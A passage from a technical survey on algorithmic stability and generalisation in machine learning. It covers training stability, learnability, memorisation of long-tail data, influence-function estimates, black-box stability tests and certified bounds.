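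| SVRG | on-average parameter stability | depends on training errors along the path | non-negative, smooth convex loss, steps at most $1/(2\beta)$ |
| Stochastic gradient descent, homogeneous network with $H=3$ | uniform stability of the loss at weights of length 1 | order $T^{m/(m+1)}/n$ | special loss, noisy labels, training loss bounded below, steps of order $1/\sqrt t$ |

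## Whether good learning requires low sensitivity

Most results in stability theory show that low sensitivity implies a small generalisation gap. Whether a rule that learns well must also be insensitive to single examples depends on what "learns well" means. If it means a small expected gap, the rule's average replace-one sensitivity must be small too, because the two are equal. Its sensitivity can still be large by stronger measures; the majority rule, for example, has a uniform stability of 1. If "learns well" means low population risk, the rule can be highly sensitive. Every learnable problem can be solved by at least one insensitive rule, but that rule may need far more data than a sensitive one.

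### Rules that minimise training error

Sensitivity and risk are most closely linked in *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, where some classifier in the class labels every example correctly. Kutin and Niyogi study rules that minimise training error in this setting, using a condition they call *training stability* $(\beta,\delta)$. For all but a fraction $\delta$ of random samples and replacements, swapping a new example into the sample must change the loss on that example and the average loss on the $n-1$ examples that stay by at most $\beta$ each.

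In the PAC setting such a rule makes no training errors, so the average loss on the shared examples is always zero. The loss on the new example is also zero once it is in the sample. Adding the example therefore changes the loss on it exactly when the old hypothesis misclassified it, which happens with probability equal to the expected population risk. So when $\beta=0$, the smallest possible $\delta$ equals the expected risk. Kutin and Niyogi conclude that $\delta$ falls exponentially with $n$ if and only if the expected risk does.

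They also state that a finite VC dimension is equivalent to an exponentially small $\delta$ for every data distribution, which is false. One counterexample is the rule that learns a cut-off on the interval from 0 to 1 by putting it at the largest input labelled $-1$. The VC dimension is 1. If the inputs are uniform and the true cut-off is 1/2, the expected risk and $\delta$ are both about $1/(n+1)$, or 0.0099 for 100 examples. A finite VC dimension does guarantee that $\delta$ goes to zero at one rate for all distributions. Kutin and Niyogi's exponential tail bound requires more than that, so it does not cover this rule.

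When no classifier in the class is perfect, training errors remain and the argument has to change. Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical Learning*, show that for rules that minimise training error, a form of leave-one-out stability is necessary and sufficient for *consistency*, meaning that the risk approaches the lowest in the class as the sample grows. A short calculation shows why. Let $h$ minimise the total loss on $S$ and let $h'$ minimise it on $S^{\setminus i}$. Then

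$$\sum_{j}\ell(h,Z_j)\le\sum_{j}\ell(h',Z_j),\qquad\sum_{j\ne i}\ell(h',Z_j)\le\sum_{j\ne i}\ell(h,Z_j).$$

Adding the inequalities leaves $\ell(h,Z_i)\le\ell(h',Z_i)$, so deleting an example never lowers the loss on it. Since the changes are never negative, their average absolute value equals the leave-one-out quantity, $\bar R_{n-1}-\mathbb{E}\,R_S(A(S))$. If the rule is consistent, $\bar R_{n-1}$ approaches the lowest risk in the class. If the lowest training error approaches the same value, the leave-one-out quantity goes to zero and the rule is stable. Conversely, the leave-one-out quantity is at least the expected excess risk after training on $n-1$ examples, so stability implies consistency.

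Sensitivity can still vanish slowly for a rule with no excess risk. *On the Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Rubinstein and Simma, 2010) studies a phase transition that Kutin and Niyogi conjectured between finite classes with a single best classifier and those with several. Suppose the majority rule predicts a coin's next flip from 1,001 earlier flips. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, replacing one of those flips changes the prediction with a probability of about 2 in 100 billion. If the coin is fair, the probability is 0.0126, even though both predictions are equally good. Good learning outside the PAC setting therefore does not require exponentially small sensitivity.

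### Learning where minimising training error fails

The necessity argument relies on the lowest training error approaching the lowest risk. This is guaranteed by *uniform convergence*, in which the largest gap between training error and risk across the whole class shrinks to zero at one rate for all distributions. For classification and regression, uniform convergence holds whenever learning is possible. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues note in *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting* that earlier work on stability and learnability focused on those cases. They wanted a result for any bounded loss and any kind of hypothesis.

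*Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* gives a convex problem in which uniform convergence fails. A hypothesis is a vector of length at most 1. Each example switches each coordinate on or off by a separate fair coin flip, and the loss is the length of the vector after the switched-off coordinates are set to zero. The zero vector therefore has zero loss on every example. With 10 examples and 1,024 coordinates, there is a 63% chance that some coordinate is off in every example. The unit vector along that coordinate then has zero training error but a risk of 1/2.

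The zero vector also has zero training error here, so a rule could avoid this problem by breaking ties well. Adding a small term to the loss removes the ties. In infinitely many dimensions, the only minimiser of training error then has a risk of at least 1/2 for any sample size, while the lowest possible risk is at most 0.01.

Regularised minimisation still solves the problem, because the earlier bound of $2LB/\sqrt n$ on its expected excess risk holds in any dimension. The proof of that bound does not use uniform convergence.

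### Every learnable problem has a stable rule

A problem is *learnable* if there is one rule $A$ and one sequence $\varepsilon(n)\to0$ such that, for every data distribution,

$$\mathbb{E}\,R(A(S))-\inf_hR(h)\le\varepsilon(n).$$

The main theorem of *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* says that a problem with bounded loss is learnable if and only if some rule has both of these properties:

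- For every sample, every set of replacements and every test example $z$, the average change $\frac1n\sum_i|\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z)-\ell(A(S),z)|$ is at most a number that goes to zero with $n$.
- For every data distribution, the expected difference between the rule's training error and the lowest possible training error is at most a number that goes to zero with $n$.

The stability condition is the same as uniform stability, except that it averages over positions instead of taking the worst one. The two properties are sufficient because stability keeps the expected gap small, and the expected excess risk is then also small by the earlier decomposition.

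In the other direction, any rule $A$ that learns the problem can be converted into a low-sensitivity rule $A'$ that also learns it. $A'$ runs $A$ on the first $\sqrt n$ examples and ignores the rest. With 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, only 100 positions can affect the output, so the average change in loss over positions is at most 0.01 on every sample. $A'$ learns only as well as $A$ does from 100 examples, and its gap is small because it does not use the other 9,900 training examples.

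We still have to show that $A'$ nearly minimises training error, although it ignores most of the sample. Imagine drawing 10 examples from the 10,000 at random, with replacement, and running $A$ on them. They are independent draws from the sample, viewed as a distribution of its own. Since $A$ learns under every distribution, its hypothesis comes close to the lowest possible training error on all 10,000 examples. But unless the draw repeats an example, which has a probability below 0.5%, the 10 examples are also independent draws from $D$. The same hypothesis therefore comes close to the lowest population risk. Its average loss on the remaining examples is close to its population risk, so the lowest training error must be close to the lowest risk. The training error of $A'$ is close to its own risk, hence to the lowest risk, and hence to the lowest training error. (The number 10 is $n^{1/4}$,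 and all these approximations improve as $n$ grows.)

If randomness is allowed, averaging the outputs of $A$ over all subsets of $\sqrt n$ examples gives a rule that is uniformly stable in the full sense and nearly minimises training error on every sample. Every learnable problem can therefore be learned by searching all learning rules for the one with the lowest sum of worst-case excess training error and worst-case sensitivity, then running that rule. However, the search is far too large to carry out.

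The theorem concerns the limit as the sample size grows to infinity, and its proof obtains stability by discarding 99% of the data. The theorem does not imply that the best rule for a given sample size is stable.

### Training error, risk and gap

The proof also shows that, for a learnable problem, any two of these properties of a rule imply the third under any data distribution: nearly minimal training error, nearly minimal risk, and a small absolute gap between training error and risk. This is because the lowest training error and the lowest risk are close to each other.

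One exception is enough to prove that a problem is not learnable. For the class of all classifiers on continuous inputs, with coin-flip labels, a rule that memorises its sample has the best possible risk, 1/2, but its training error is zero, so the gap between the two is 1/2. Therefore, no rule can learn this class under every distribution.

Low risk alone implies neither of the other properties, even if it holds under every distribution. The rule mentioned earlier returns its own sample as a set, or the empty set if any example repeats, and has a loss of 1 on every point in the set it returns. Its gap is $-1$ for continuous data, but the same article proves that it learns its problem under every distribution. Returning the empty set keeps its risk low when a few values are common. This cannot happen in classification, because every rule has a small gap when the VC dimension is finite.

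### Gradient descent that underfits

Unlike rules that return their own sample, stochastic gradient descent is not artificial. Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) analyse a single pass through the data on convex losses with bounded slope in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. With steps of order $1/\sqrt n$, the method's excess risk is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ for every data distribution. But they construct a problem where its training error exceeds its population risk by a constant, however large $n$ is.

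In the construction, an example is a long list of zeros and ones in which ones are very rare. The main part of the loss is the length of the parameter vector restricted to the coordinates where the example has a one. A new example almost never has a one where the vector is non-zero, so the population risk is close to zero everywhere.

With enough coordinates, though, there are always some where every example so far has a one. A second part of the loss records these coordinates in spare dimensions of the parameter vector and adjusts the gradient so that the next step moves along one of them. Later examples almost certainly have a zero on that coordinate, so later steps don't undo the move. After $n$ steps of size $\eta$, the vector has $n$ coordinates equal to $-\eta$, so its length is $\eta\sqrt n$, which is 1 when $\eta=1/\sqrt n$. The earliest examples have ones on nearly all these coordinates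 and the latest on very few, so the final vector's average training loss is about 2/3.

The gap is large and negative, and so is the average replace-one sensitivity, which means that including an example in the sample raises the loss on it. Koren and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not stable in any sense here, because even the weakest notion of stability is equivalent to a small expected gap. The usual proof that one-pass gradient descent learns still holds, because each example is new when the method reaches it, so its loss at that point measures population risk directly. The proof does not use the training error of the final vector.

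The example needs a loss with kinks and at least $2^{4n\log n}$ dimensions. For smooth convex losses, the stability bound given earlier limits the gap to order $1/\sqrt n$ for the same steps. Even with kinks, Koren and colleagues show that the expected gap cannot be much above zero, because gradient descent has a risk close to the best possible, and in convex problems the lowest training error is on average at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ below the best risk. So in this setting gradient descent can underfit without raising its risk much, but it cannot overfit much.

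If only the average loss must be convex, and not the loss on each example, the expected gap can change sign. A similar construction then steers gradient descent towards vectors that overfit the sample, which makes the expected gap positive and of order $\eta^2n$. For $\eta=1/\sqrt n$ this is again a constant, and the risk is still close to the best possible.

Drawing the examples with replacement removes the large gap in the convex case. With $n$ steps and a suitable weighted average of the vectors, both the excess risk and the absolute value of the expected gap are of order $1/\sqrt n$. The method can still be very sensitive by every measure stronger than average replace-one sensitivity.

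### Data with many rare cases

High sensitivity neither harms nor helps in these constructions. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that high sensitivity is necessary for low risk on some data with a *long tail*, meaning many kinds of example that are individually rare but common in total. For example, a photograph collection may have thousands of possible combinations of bird species, angle and background, most of which appear once or not at all.

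Feldman's basic model has a finite set of points with unknown labels and unknown frequencies. A small case has 1,000 training examples, drawn from 500 common points, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and 500,000 rare points, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. Each group makes up half of the data. The labels are independent fair coin flips, so a learner can only learn a point's label by seeing that point in training.

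On average, about 684 points appear exactly once in the training sample, of which about 184 are common and 500 are rare. Learning the label of a common point removes an expected error of 1/2 on a thousandth of all future data, while learning the label of a rare point gains practically nothing. Ignoring the 500 rare points would increase the risk of a rule given the frequencies by only 0.00025. But nothing in the sample distinguishes a common point seen once from a rare one, so a rule must also memorise the 500 rare points to gain the benefit of the 184 common ones.

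The table compares two rules. The first memorises every label it sees and guesses on all other points. The second memorises only the labels of points it has seen at least twice. In the lower half, 50 points with a frequency of 1/100 each replace the 500 common points.

| Frequency of common points | Rule | Training error | Population risk | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | memorises every label | 0 | 0.342 | 0.342 |
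| 1/1,000 | ignores points seen once | 0.342 | 0.434 | 0.092 |
| 1/100 | memorises every label | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1/100 | ignores points seen once | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.0004 |

In the upper half, the more cautious rule cuts the gap by nearly three quarters but raises the risk by 0.092. In the lower half, it removes almost the whole gap and raises the risk by less than 0.0004, because almost every common point appears several times and nearly all the points seen once are rare. Memorising single examples matters only when points with frequencies near $1/n$ make up a substantial share of the data.

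Feldman's theorem states this for any list of possible frequencies. If $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen point, then a point that appears once in the sample has an expected frequency of

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

Every rule's expected risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk by at least $\tau_1$ times the expected number of points seen once that the rule gets wrong. In the upper half of the table, $\tau_1$ is 0.00027 and the cautious rule gets about 342 of these points wrong, which gives the excess of 0.092. With 50,000 examples from a Zipf distribution over 50,000 points, where the $i$-th most common point has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, guessing on points seen once adds 4 percentage points to an optimal error of 8.5%. The result extends to noisy labels as long as the observed label is more likely to be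 right than any other.

Real images almost never repeat exactly, so fitting one training image has no direct effect on risk. For example, one could alter a classifier to misclassify its training images without changing its other predictions. Feldman therefore treats each point as a subpopulation of similar images and assumes that a rule's prediction on one image carries over to the rest. This assumption holds for nearest-neighbour rules when subpopulations form separate clusters, and Feldman proves it for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions. It is plausible for neural networks.

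As indirect evidence, Feldman cites the lower accuracy of networks trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one label. These networks reached 98% on handwritten digits and 82.7% on house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% without privacy. But differential privacy limits more than label memorisation, so the failure to memorise rare examples may not explain the whole loss of accuracy. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theoretical result that memorisation is necessary extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model combine rare features.

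The identity between sensitivity and the gap still holds here. For the rule that memorises every label, sensitivity and gap are both 0.342. High sensitivity implies a large gap, but in this case the rule with the larger gap has the lower risk. Feldman's measure of memorisation is a leave-one-out version of this sensitivity, and the next section describes attempts to measure it.

Feldman's result also does not contradict the theorem that every learnable problem has a stable rule. The example above has 500,500 points, so many millions of training examples could include nearly all of them repeatedly, and a rule would not need to rely on any single training example. With 1,000 training examples, the stable rule from the proof would use only about 32 and have a risk of 0.492, hardly better than guessing.

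Feldman points out that a designer cannot use bounds that hold for every data distribution to decide how much a learning rule should memorise. Such bounds must also hold when all the points seen once are rare, and memorising those points does not help in that case. Choosing between the two rules in the table requires some prior knowledge about frequencies.

### Equally sensitive rules with different risks

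*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* also addresses the role of prior knowledge. It argues that classical statistical theory is not enough to explain the success of general-purpose AI models. Classical theory can guarantee that test error is close to training error, but it cannot predict which rules will achieve a low training error on a new problem. The paper mainly criticises the theory of small hypothesis classes, but the objection applies equally to stability.

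Its example uses functions on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. Someone observes that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The functions $x$ and $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$ both fit these observations, but the first maps 0 to 0 and the second maps 0 to 9. The first belongs to the class of all functions $ax+b$ and the second to the class of all functions $x^3-4x^2+ax+b$. Each class has 361 members, so counting hypotheses gives both the same bound on the gap.

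Sensitivity does not distinguish the two classes either. Any rule for the first class becomes a rule for the second if we subtract $x^3-4x^2$ from every label before training and add it back to every prediction. Under the 0-1 loss, this change does not affect the worst-case sensitivity. But if the true function is $x$, the original rule can learn it, while the modified rule will have a high training error on most samples.

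No Free Lunch theorems generalise the point. Averaged over all possible functions, no method predicts unseen values better than chance, so a method that does well on some functions must do badly on others. Past experience cannot settle which method to use, because choosing a method from experience is itself a learning problem. The paper's answer is to prefer predictions that come from short programs with access to all the information already available. This is a version of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no computer can run exactly.

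## Measuring sensitivity and testing whether it predicts overfitting

No formula gives the average replace-one sensitivity of a large neural network, so researchers have to estimate it. Testing on held-out examples is usually an easier way to find the generalisation gap, since 1,000 of them are enough to measure a classifier's error rate to within about 0.04 at 95% confidence. Estimating sensitivity is worthwhile when there are no examples to spare for testing, or when researchers want to explain the gap as well as measure it.

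### Retraining and random seeds

The direct way to measure sensitivity is to train on a sample, replace one example with a fresh one, train again, and compare the two losses on the removed example. The majority rule's loss changes in only 4% of such trials, so estimating its sensitivity of 0.0398 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 380 pairs of runs, each pair on a new sample.

A network's result also depends on its random seed. Suppose half of all runs classify a certain image correctly, and removing one training example changes this proportion by 0.01. With independent seeds, estimating the change with a standard error of 0.005 takes 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. Whether the two runs share a seed affects the average absolute change but not the average signed change, which equals the generalisation gap. A shared seed reduces the noise only while the two runs stay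 close together, and non-convex training can drive them apart.

### Memorisation scores

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, set out to test Feldman's argument that memorising rare cases lowers risk. For a training input $x_i$ with label $y_i$, their *memorisation score* is

$$\mathrm{mem}_i=\Pr\big[A(S)\text{ predicts }y_i\text{ at }x_i\big]-\Pr\big[A(S^{\setminus i})\text{ predicts }y_i\text{ at }x_i\big],$$

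where the probabilities are over the seed. Under the 0-1 loss, this is the rise in the expected loss on an example when it leaves the sample. The average score is therefore the leave-one-out error minus the training error, which is the leave-one-out version of the gap.

For the majority rule with ties broken by a fair coin, the average score is 0.252 on samples that split 51 to 50, as found earlier, and 0 on all others. The average over all samples is again 0.0398. But the scores from a single sample predict the gap on that sample poorly. With 60 heads and 41 tails, for example, all the scores are zero but the gap is 0.094.

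Estimating every score directly with a standard deviation of 0.1 would take about five million training runs on 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead train $t$ models, each on a random 70% of the sample. For each example, they compare the models that had it in their subset with the models that did not. Every model contributes to the score of every example, so the number of runs no longer grows with $n$. Let $p$ be the smaller of the included and excluded shares, here 0.3. The mean squared error of each estimate is then at most

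$$\frac1{pt}+\frac1{(1-p)t}+\frac{e^{-pt/16}}2.$$

With 4,000 models, the square root of this bound is 0.035.

Both groups of models train on the same number of examples, so the comparison in effect replaces the example instead of deleting it. The average estimated score is the models' error on examples they did not train on minus their error on examples they trained on. Its expected value is exactly the generalisation gap at $0.7n$ examples. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 classes, the models classified 72.3% of test pictures correctly. If they fitted their own subsets almost perfectly, the average score must be about 0.28. The individual scores show which examples produce the gap, but a held-out set would have given the same average.

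Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, a larger benchmark with 1,000 classes. About 18,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training pictures had scores above 0.25, including many mislabelled or ambiguous ones that no other picture could help to predict. On ImageNet, 32% of examples scored at least 0.3. Removing these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random examples.

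They also found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 in which a memorised training picture raised the accuracy on one test picture of the same class by at least 0.15. Retraining without the training pictures in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. The 888 test pictures in the pairs accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost, which is good evidence for Feldman's argument. However, the pairs with an increase above 0.4, fewer than 20% of the pairs, almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which violate the assumption that examples are independent.

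Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster version. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation of each picture, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. This cut the training time by a factor of 720 but found only 38 pictures with scores above 0.25. It failed because the representation had already been fitted to every picture, so leaving a picture out of the last step did not remove its influence on the model.

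### Estimates without retraining

*Influence functions*, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect of removing an example from the model trained on the full sample. Suppose the parameters $w$ minimise the total training loss, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of that loss at $w$. Removing example $i$ takes away its pull on the minimum, and to first order the minimiser moves by

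$$w^{\setminus i}-w\approx H^{-1}\nabla\ell(w,Z_i).$$

For the average $m$ of 101 coin flips under the squared loss, the estimated shift is $(m-Z_i)/101$, while the exact shift is $(m-Z_i)/100$. Multiplying the estimated shift by the slope of the loss at $Z_i$ and averaging gives an expected sensitivity of 0.00490, compared with a true gap of 0.00495.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it, which is usually false for neural networks. *Unrolled differentiation* avoids this assumption by following the effect of one example's weight through every training step. At each step, the curvature of the loss changes the accumulated effect, and steps that use the example also add to it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves that influence functions approximate this calculation after long enough training,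 under conditions that do not include convexity. Unrolled differentiation tends to be more accurate in experiments but takes more computation.

Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, derive estimates that also apply before training has finished. They treat the state of an optimiser as an approximate probability distribution over parameters. In Bayesian statistics each example multiplies such a distribution by a factor, so removing the example means dividing by its factor. For common optimisers, this amounts to taking the optimiser's own step on that example in the opposite direction. The resulting change in the model's output at example $i$ is approximately

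$$f_i(w^{\setminus i})-f_i(w)\approx v_ie_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the prediction error and $v_i$ measures how uncertain the model's output is at that example. A model is therefore most sensitive to examples on which it is both wrong and uncertain. In linear regression the formula is exact if $v_i$ is the uncertainty without the example. For the average of 101 flips, $v_i=1/100$ and $e_i=m-Z_i$. Shifting each output by $v_ie_i$ and averaging the losses gives an estimate of the leave-one-out loss, without retraining or held-out data.

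### Shifts in the distribution of trained models

A single number may not capture how an example affects a randomised learning rule. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore compare the distribution of a measurement, such as the loss on a test point, over training runs with and without the example. They may compare the means or variances, or compute the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression problem, removing the example that changed the distribution most barely moved the mean prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

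The expected gap depends only on the mean loss on the removed example. A change in variance alone doesn't affect it, but matters to someone who wants repeated runs to agree. The distributional view also explains why influence functions often fail to predict the result of a single leave-one-out retraining. On a large data set, removing one example shifts the distribution very little, and noise from the seed hides the shift. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining is noisy and that the influence estimates may be sound.

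### What black-box tests cannot establish

None of these estimates measures worst-case sensitivity. The majority rule has a uniform stability of 1, but on a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, no feasible number of random replacements would reveal a change in its prediction.

Even typical sensitivity is hard to certify. In *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, Kim and Barber (2021) call a rule $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable if deleting one training example changes its prediction at a new input by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. A black-box test may run the rule on any number of real or invented data sets but may not inspect its code. The test must also be valid, meaning that it passes any unstable rule with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the data distribution.

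Let $\delta^*$ be the true probability of a change larger than $\varepsilon$. Kim and Barber prove that a valid test passes a stable rule with probability at most

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1-\delta^*}{1-\delta}\right)^{\kappa},$$

or 1 if this is larger. Here $\kappa$ is roughly the number of separate samples of size $n$ that the available data can fill. Suppose $\alpha=\delta=0.1$ and there is only one sample, so $\kappa=1$. Even a rule whose predictions never change then passes with probability at most $0.1/0.9\approx0.11$, hardly better than the 0.1 allowed for an unstable rule.

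The proof alters a stable rule so that deleting an example causes a large change whenever the sample contains one special value, which the test never tries. With continuous data, such a value always exists. The proof then alters the data distribution so that the special value is just common enough to make the altered rule unstable. The test may pass this rule with probability at most $\alpha$. But it cannot distinguish the altered rule and distribution from the originals unless the special value appears in the available data, and the probability that the value is absent is about $((1-\delta)/(1-\delta^*))^\kappa$. Dividing $\alpha$ by this probability gives the bound.

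More computation therefore cannot make up for a shortage of data. In many cases the best possible test splits the data into separate samples, trains twice on each, and counts how often the output changes. With $\alpha=\delta=0.1$, a rule whose output never changes is certain to pass once there are 22 samples, so certifying it at 10,000 training examples takes 220,000 labelled examples.

Kim and Barber extend the result to tests that can inspect the fitted function but not the procedure that produced it, and the bound hardly changes. Knowing that the rule always returns, say, a linear function does not help. The bound disappears if inputs and labels both come from known countable sets, because a test with unlimited running time could then try every sample, though this is not feasible in practice.

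One way around the limit is to build stability into the rule. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker cite 2024 work by Soloff, Barber and Willett that uses bagging to guarantee stability with few assumptions about the underlying rule, and a 2025 extension to ranking problems. Another way, which Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker take in their own method, is to analyse the training procedure itself rather than treat it as a black box.

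### The objection from random labels

The experiment with random CIFAR-10 labels described earlier comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several networks on the true labels and on random ones, with the same training settings. The table gives the gaps in error rate for networks trained without weight decay or data augmentation.

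| Network | Gap with true labels | Gap with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| AlexNet | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 0.49 | 0.89 |

Zhang and colleagues found that training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy with random labels on more than a million images. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the gap between training and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

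These results rule out uniform stability as an explanation for the small gap with true labels. A network's uniform stability $\gamma$ is the same for both data sets, because the definition takes the worst case over all samples. Since $\gamma$ is also at least as large as the expected gap under any distribution, the results with random labels imply that it is about 0.9 or more for each of these networks, and so is the bound it gives on the gap with true labels. The same reasoning applies to TV-stability, and to Dong and Yoshida's average sensitivity, which also takes the worst sample. Hardt and Recht add that relabelling the data does not change uniform stability.

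The objection does not apply to a measure that averages over the data distribution. Average replace-one sensitivity equals the generalisation gap, so it is 0.14 for the Inception network trained with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. With random labels, each picture's memorisation score is about 0.9, since a network that has not seen the label guesses it correctly one time in ten. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weakest form of stability is equivalent to the gap and depends on the data, but note that researchers had found it difficult to use.

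This reply shows that sensitivity is compatible with the experiment, but an identity cannot explain why sensitivity is low for true labels. An explanation would have to derive the low value from something else, such as the structure of the pictures or the course of training. Hardt and Recht think a notion of stability that takes the data into account might do this.

### Leave-one-out and disagreement studies

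Early attempts to detect the effect of single examples on networks had little success. Feldman and Zhang mention a 2019 study by Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot that searched MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for individual training digits that clearly influenced individual test digits, and found none. Feldman and Zhang found 35 such pairs by training networks on random subsets of the data.

In 2022, Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi studied networks so wide that they behave like kernel methods. For these networks, a formula gives the leave-one-out error without retraining. They reported that this error reflects the harm that random labels do. The estimate uses only the training data, so it is a prediction of test error, though only for these simplified networks.

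In 2021, Jiang, Nagarajan, Baek and Kolter reported that two networks trained on the same data with different seeds disagree on unlabelled test inputs about as often as each is wrong. Their disagreement reflects sensitivity to the seed rather than to a single training example, and its rate cannot match the error rate for every learning rule. For example, two runs of the majority rule on the same coin flips always agree, but each is wrong on about half of new flips.

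### Certified bounds for one training procedure

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker calculate how much changes to a given training sample could affect training. Their software follows the training steps and keeps an interval for each parameter that is certain to contain its value if up to $k$ training examples are replaced arbitrarily. It then uses these intervals to bound the change in the loss.

Low sensitivity on one sample does not imply low sensitivity on others, so they also consider the samples around it. Let $\epsilon(S)$ be the sensitivity at a sample $S$, and let $d(S,S^*)$ be the number of examples in which $S$ and $S^*$ differ. They define

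$$B_\beta(S)=\sup_{S^*}\epsilon(S^*)\,e^{-\beta d(S,S^*)}.$$

Replacing one example changes the logarithm of $B_\beta$ by at most $\beta$, so its value on one random sample is a reliable guide to its average. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the observed sample,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{gap}\le B_\beta(S)\exp\left(\beta\sqrt{\frac n2\ln\frac1\delta}+\frac{n\beta^2}8\right).$$

For $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ and $\delta=0.05$, the exponential factor is about 3.9. Under the distance loss, a rule that predicts the share of heads in 101 flips has $\epsilon=1/101$ on every sample. The bound is therefore 0.038, while the true gap is 0.005. The majority rule on 60 heads and 41 tails is insensitive to any single replacement, but nine replacements can produce a 51–50 split, where $\epsilon=1$. The discount for nine replacements only reduces this to 0.41, so the bound is 1.6, which is useless.

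The experiments used small networks to classify two-dimensional points, separate odd from even digits, separate animals from other objects, and detect hate speech from the fixed outputs of language models with one to two billion parameters or somewhat more. In the main digit, object and speech experiments, the certified part was a classifier with 16 hidden units, trained on 500 examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds orders of magnitude smaller than earlier rigorous ones. Certifying 100 values of $k$ took two to four seconds. An approximate bound from earlier work repeatedly fell below the true gap.

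One version of the method evaluates the loss intervals on 500 to 1,000 held-out examples, which in the digit, object and speech experiments is at least as many as the classifiers were trained on. The method is not circular, because it never uses the trained classifier's errors on these examples as its estimate, but the gap could have been measured directly on the same examples. The bounds are better evidence of what software can guarantee than of whether sensitivity predicts the gap. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker warn that a smaller bound may reflect tighter intervals instead of better generalisation.

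### Predictions during training

Nickl and colleagues tested whether their leave-one-out estimate, which uses only training data, follows the test loss during training. For ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, on CIFAR-10, the two curves showed similar trends. The match was good for an optimiser that maintains its own estimate of uncertainty. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the estimate worked poorly when it used a crude approximation of the curvature and only moderately when it used a better one. Both versions became worse when the model overfitted, which is when a warning would be most useful. Nickl and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty on large weights in three smaller networks, and there the estimate matched the test loss almost perfectly.

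Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe how the gap builds up. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the average rise in loss on a training example when training up to time $t$ leaves it out. For gradient descent with very small steps,

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=-c(t)\,\Delta(t)+b(t).$$

The term $b(t)$ is the new sensitivity from the left-out example, and it equals the total variance of the gradients across training examples divided by $n-1$. The *contraction factor* $c(t)$ measures how strongly the remaining examples pull the two runs back together. For the average of 101 coin flips under half the squared loss, $b$ is about 0.0025 throughout and $c$ is close to 1. The sensitivity therefore rises from zero and levels off at 0.0025, which is the gap for this loss.

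In experiments with handwritten digits and small pictures, the solution of this equation followed the measured gap closely throughout training, but the agreement is nearly circular. To calculate $c(t)$, Yang and Chaudhari retrained each network 100 times without a small group of examples, and used the losses and gradients on the omitted examples. Because the definition of $c(t)$ divides by $\Delta(t)$, solving the equation gives back the leave-out gap used to calculate $c(t)$. The experiments confirm that the numerical approximations work and that the leave-out gap is close to the ordinary one, as the theory implies.

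Yang and Chaudhari express the leave-out gap in terms of the network's initial errors and a matrix that depends on the whole course of training. This decomposition is more informative than the match. With 2,000 digits labelled as even or odd, the gap in cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was 0.118, compared with 1.372 for random labels. With true labels, 87% of the initial error lay in the 5% of directions that contribute least to the gap, compared with 8% for random labels. This describes how the two cases differ, though the matrix again depends on the leave-out runs.

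Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, uses a similar recursion to bound the distance between two runs on neighbouring samples:

$$C_{t+1}=a_tC_t+b_t.$$

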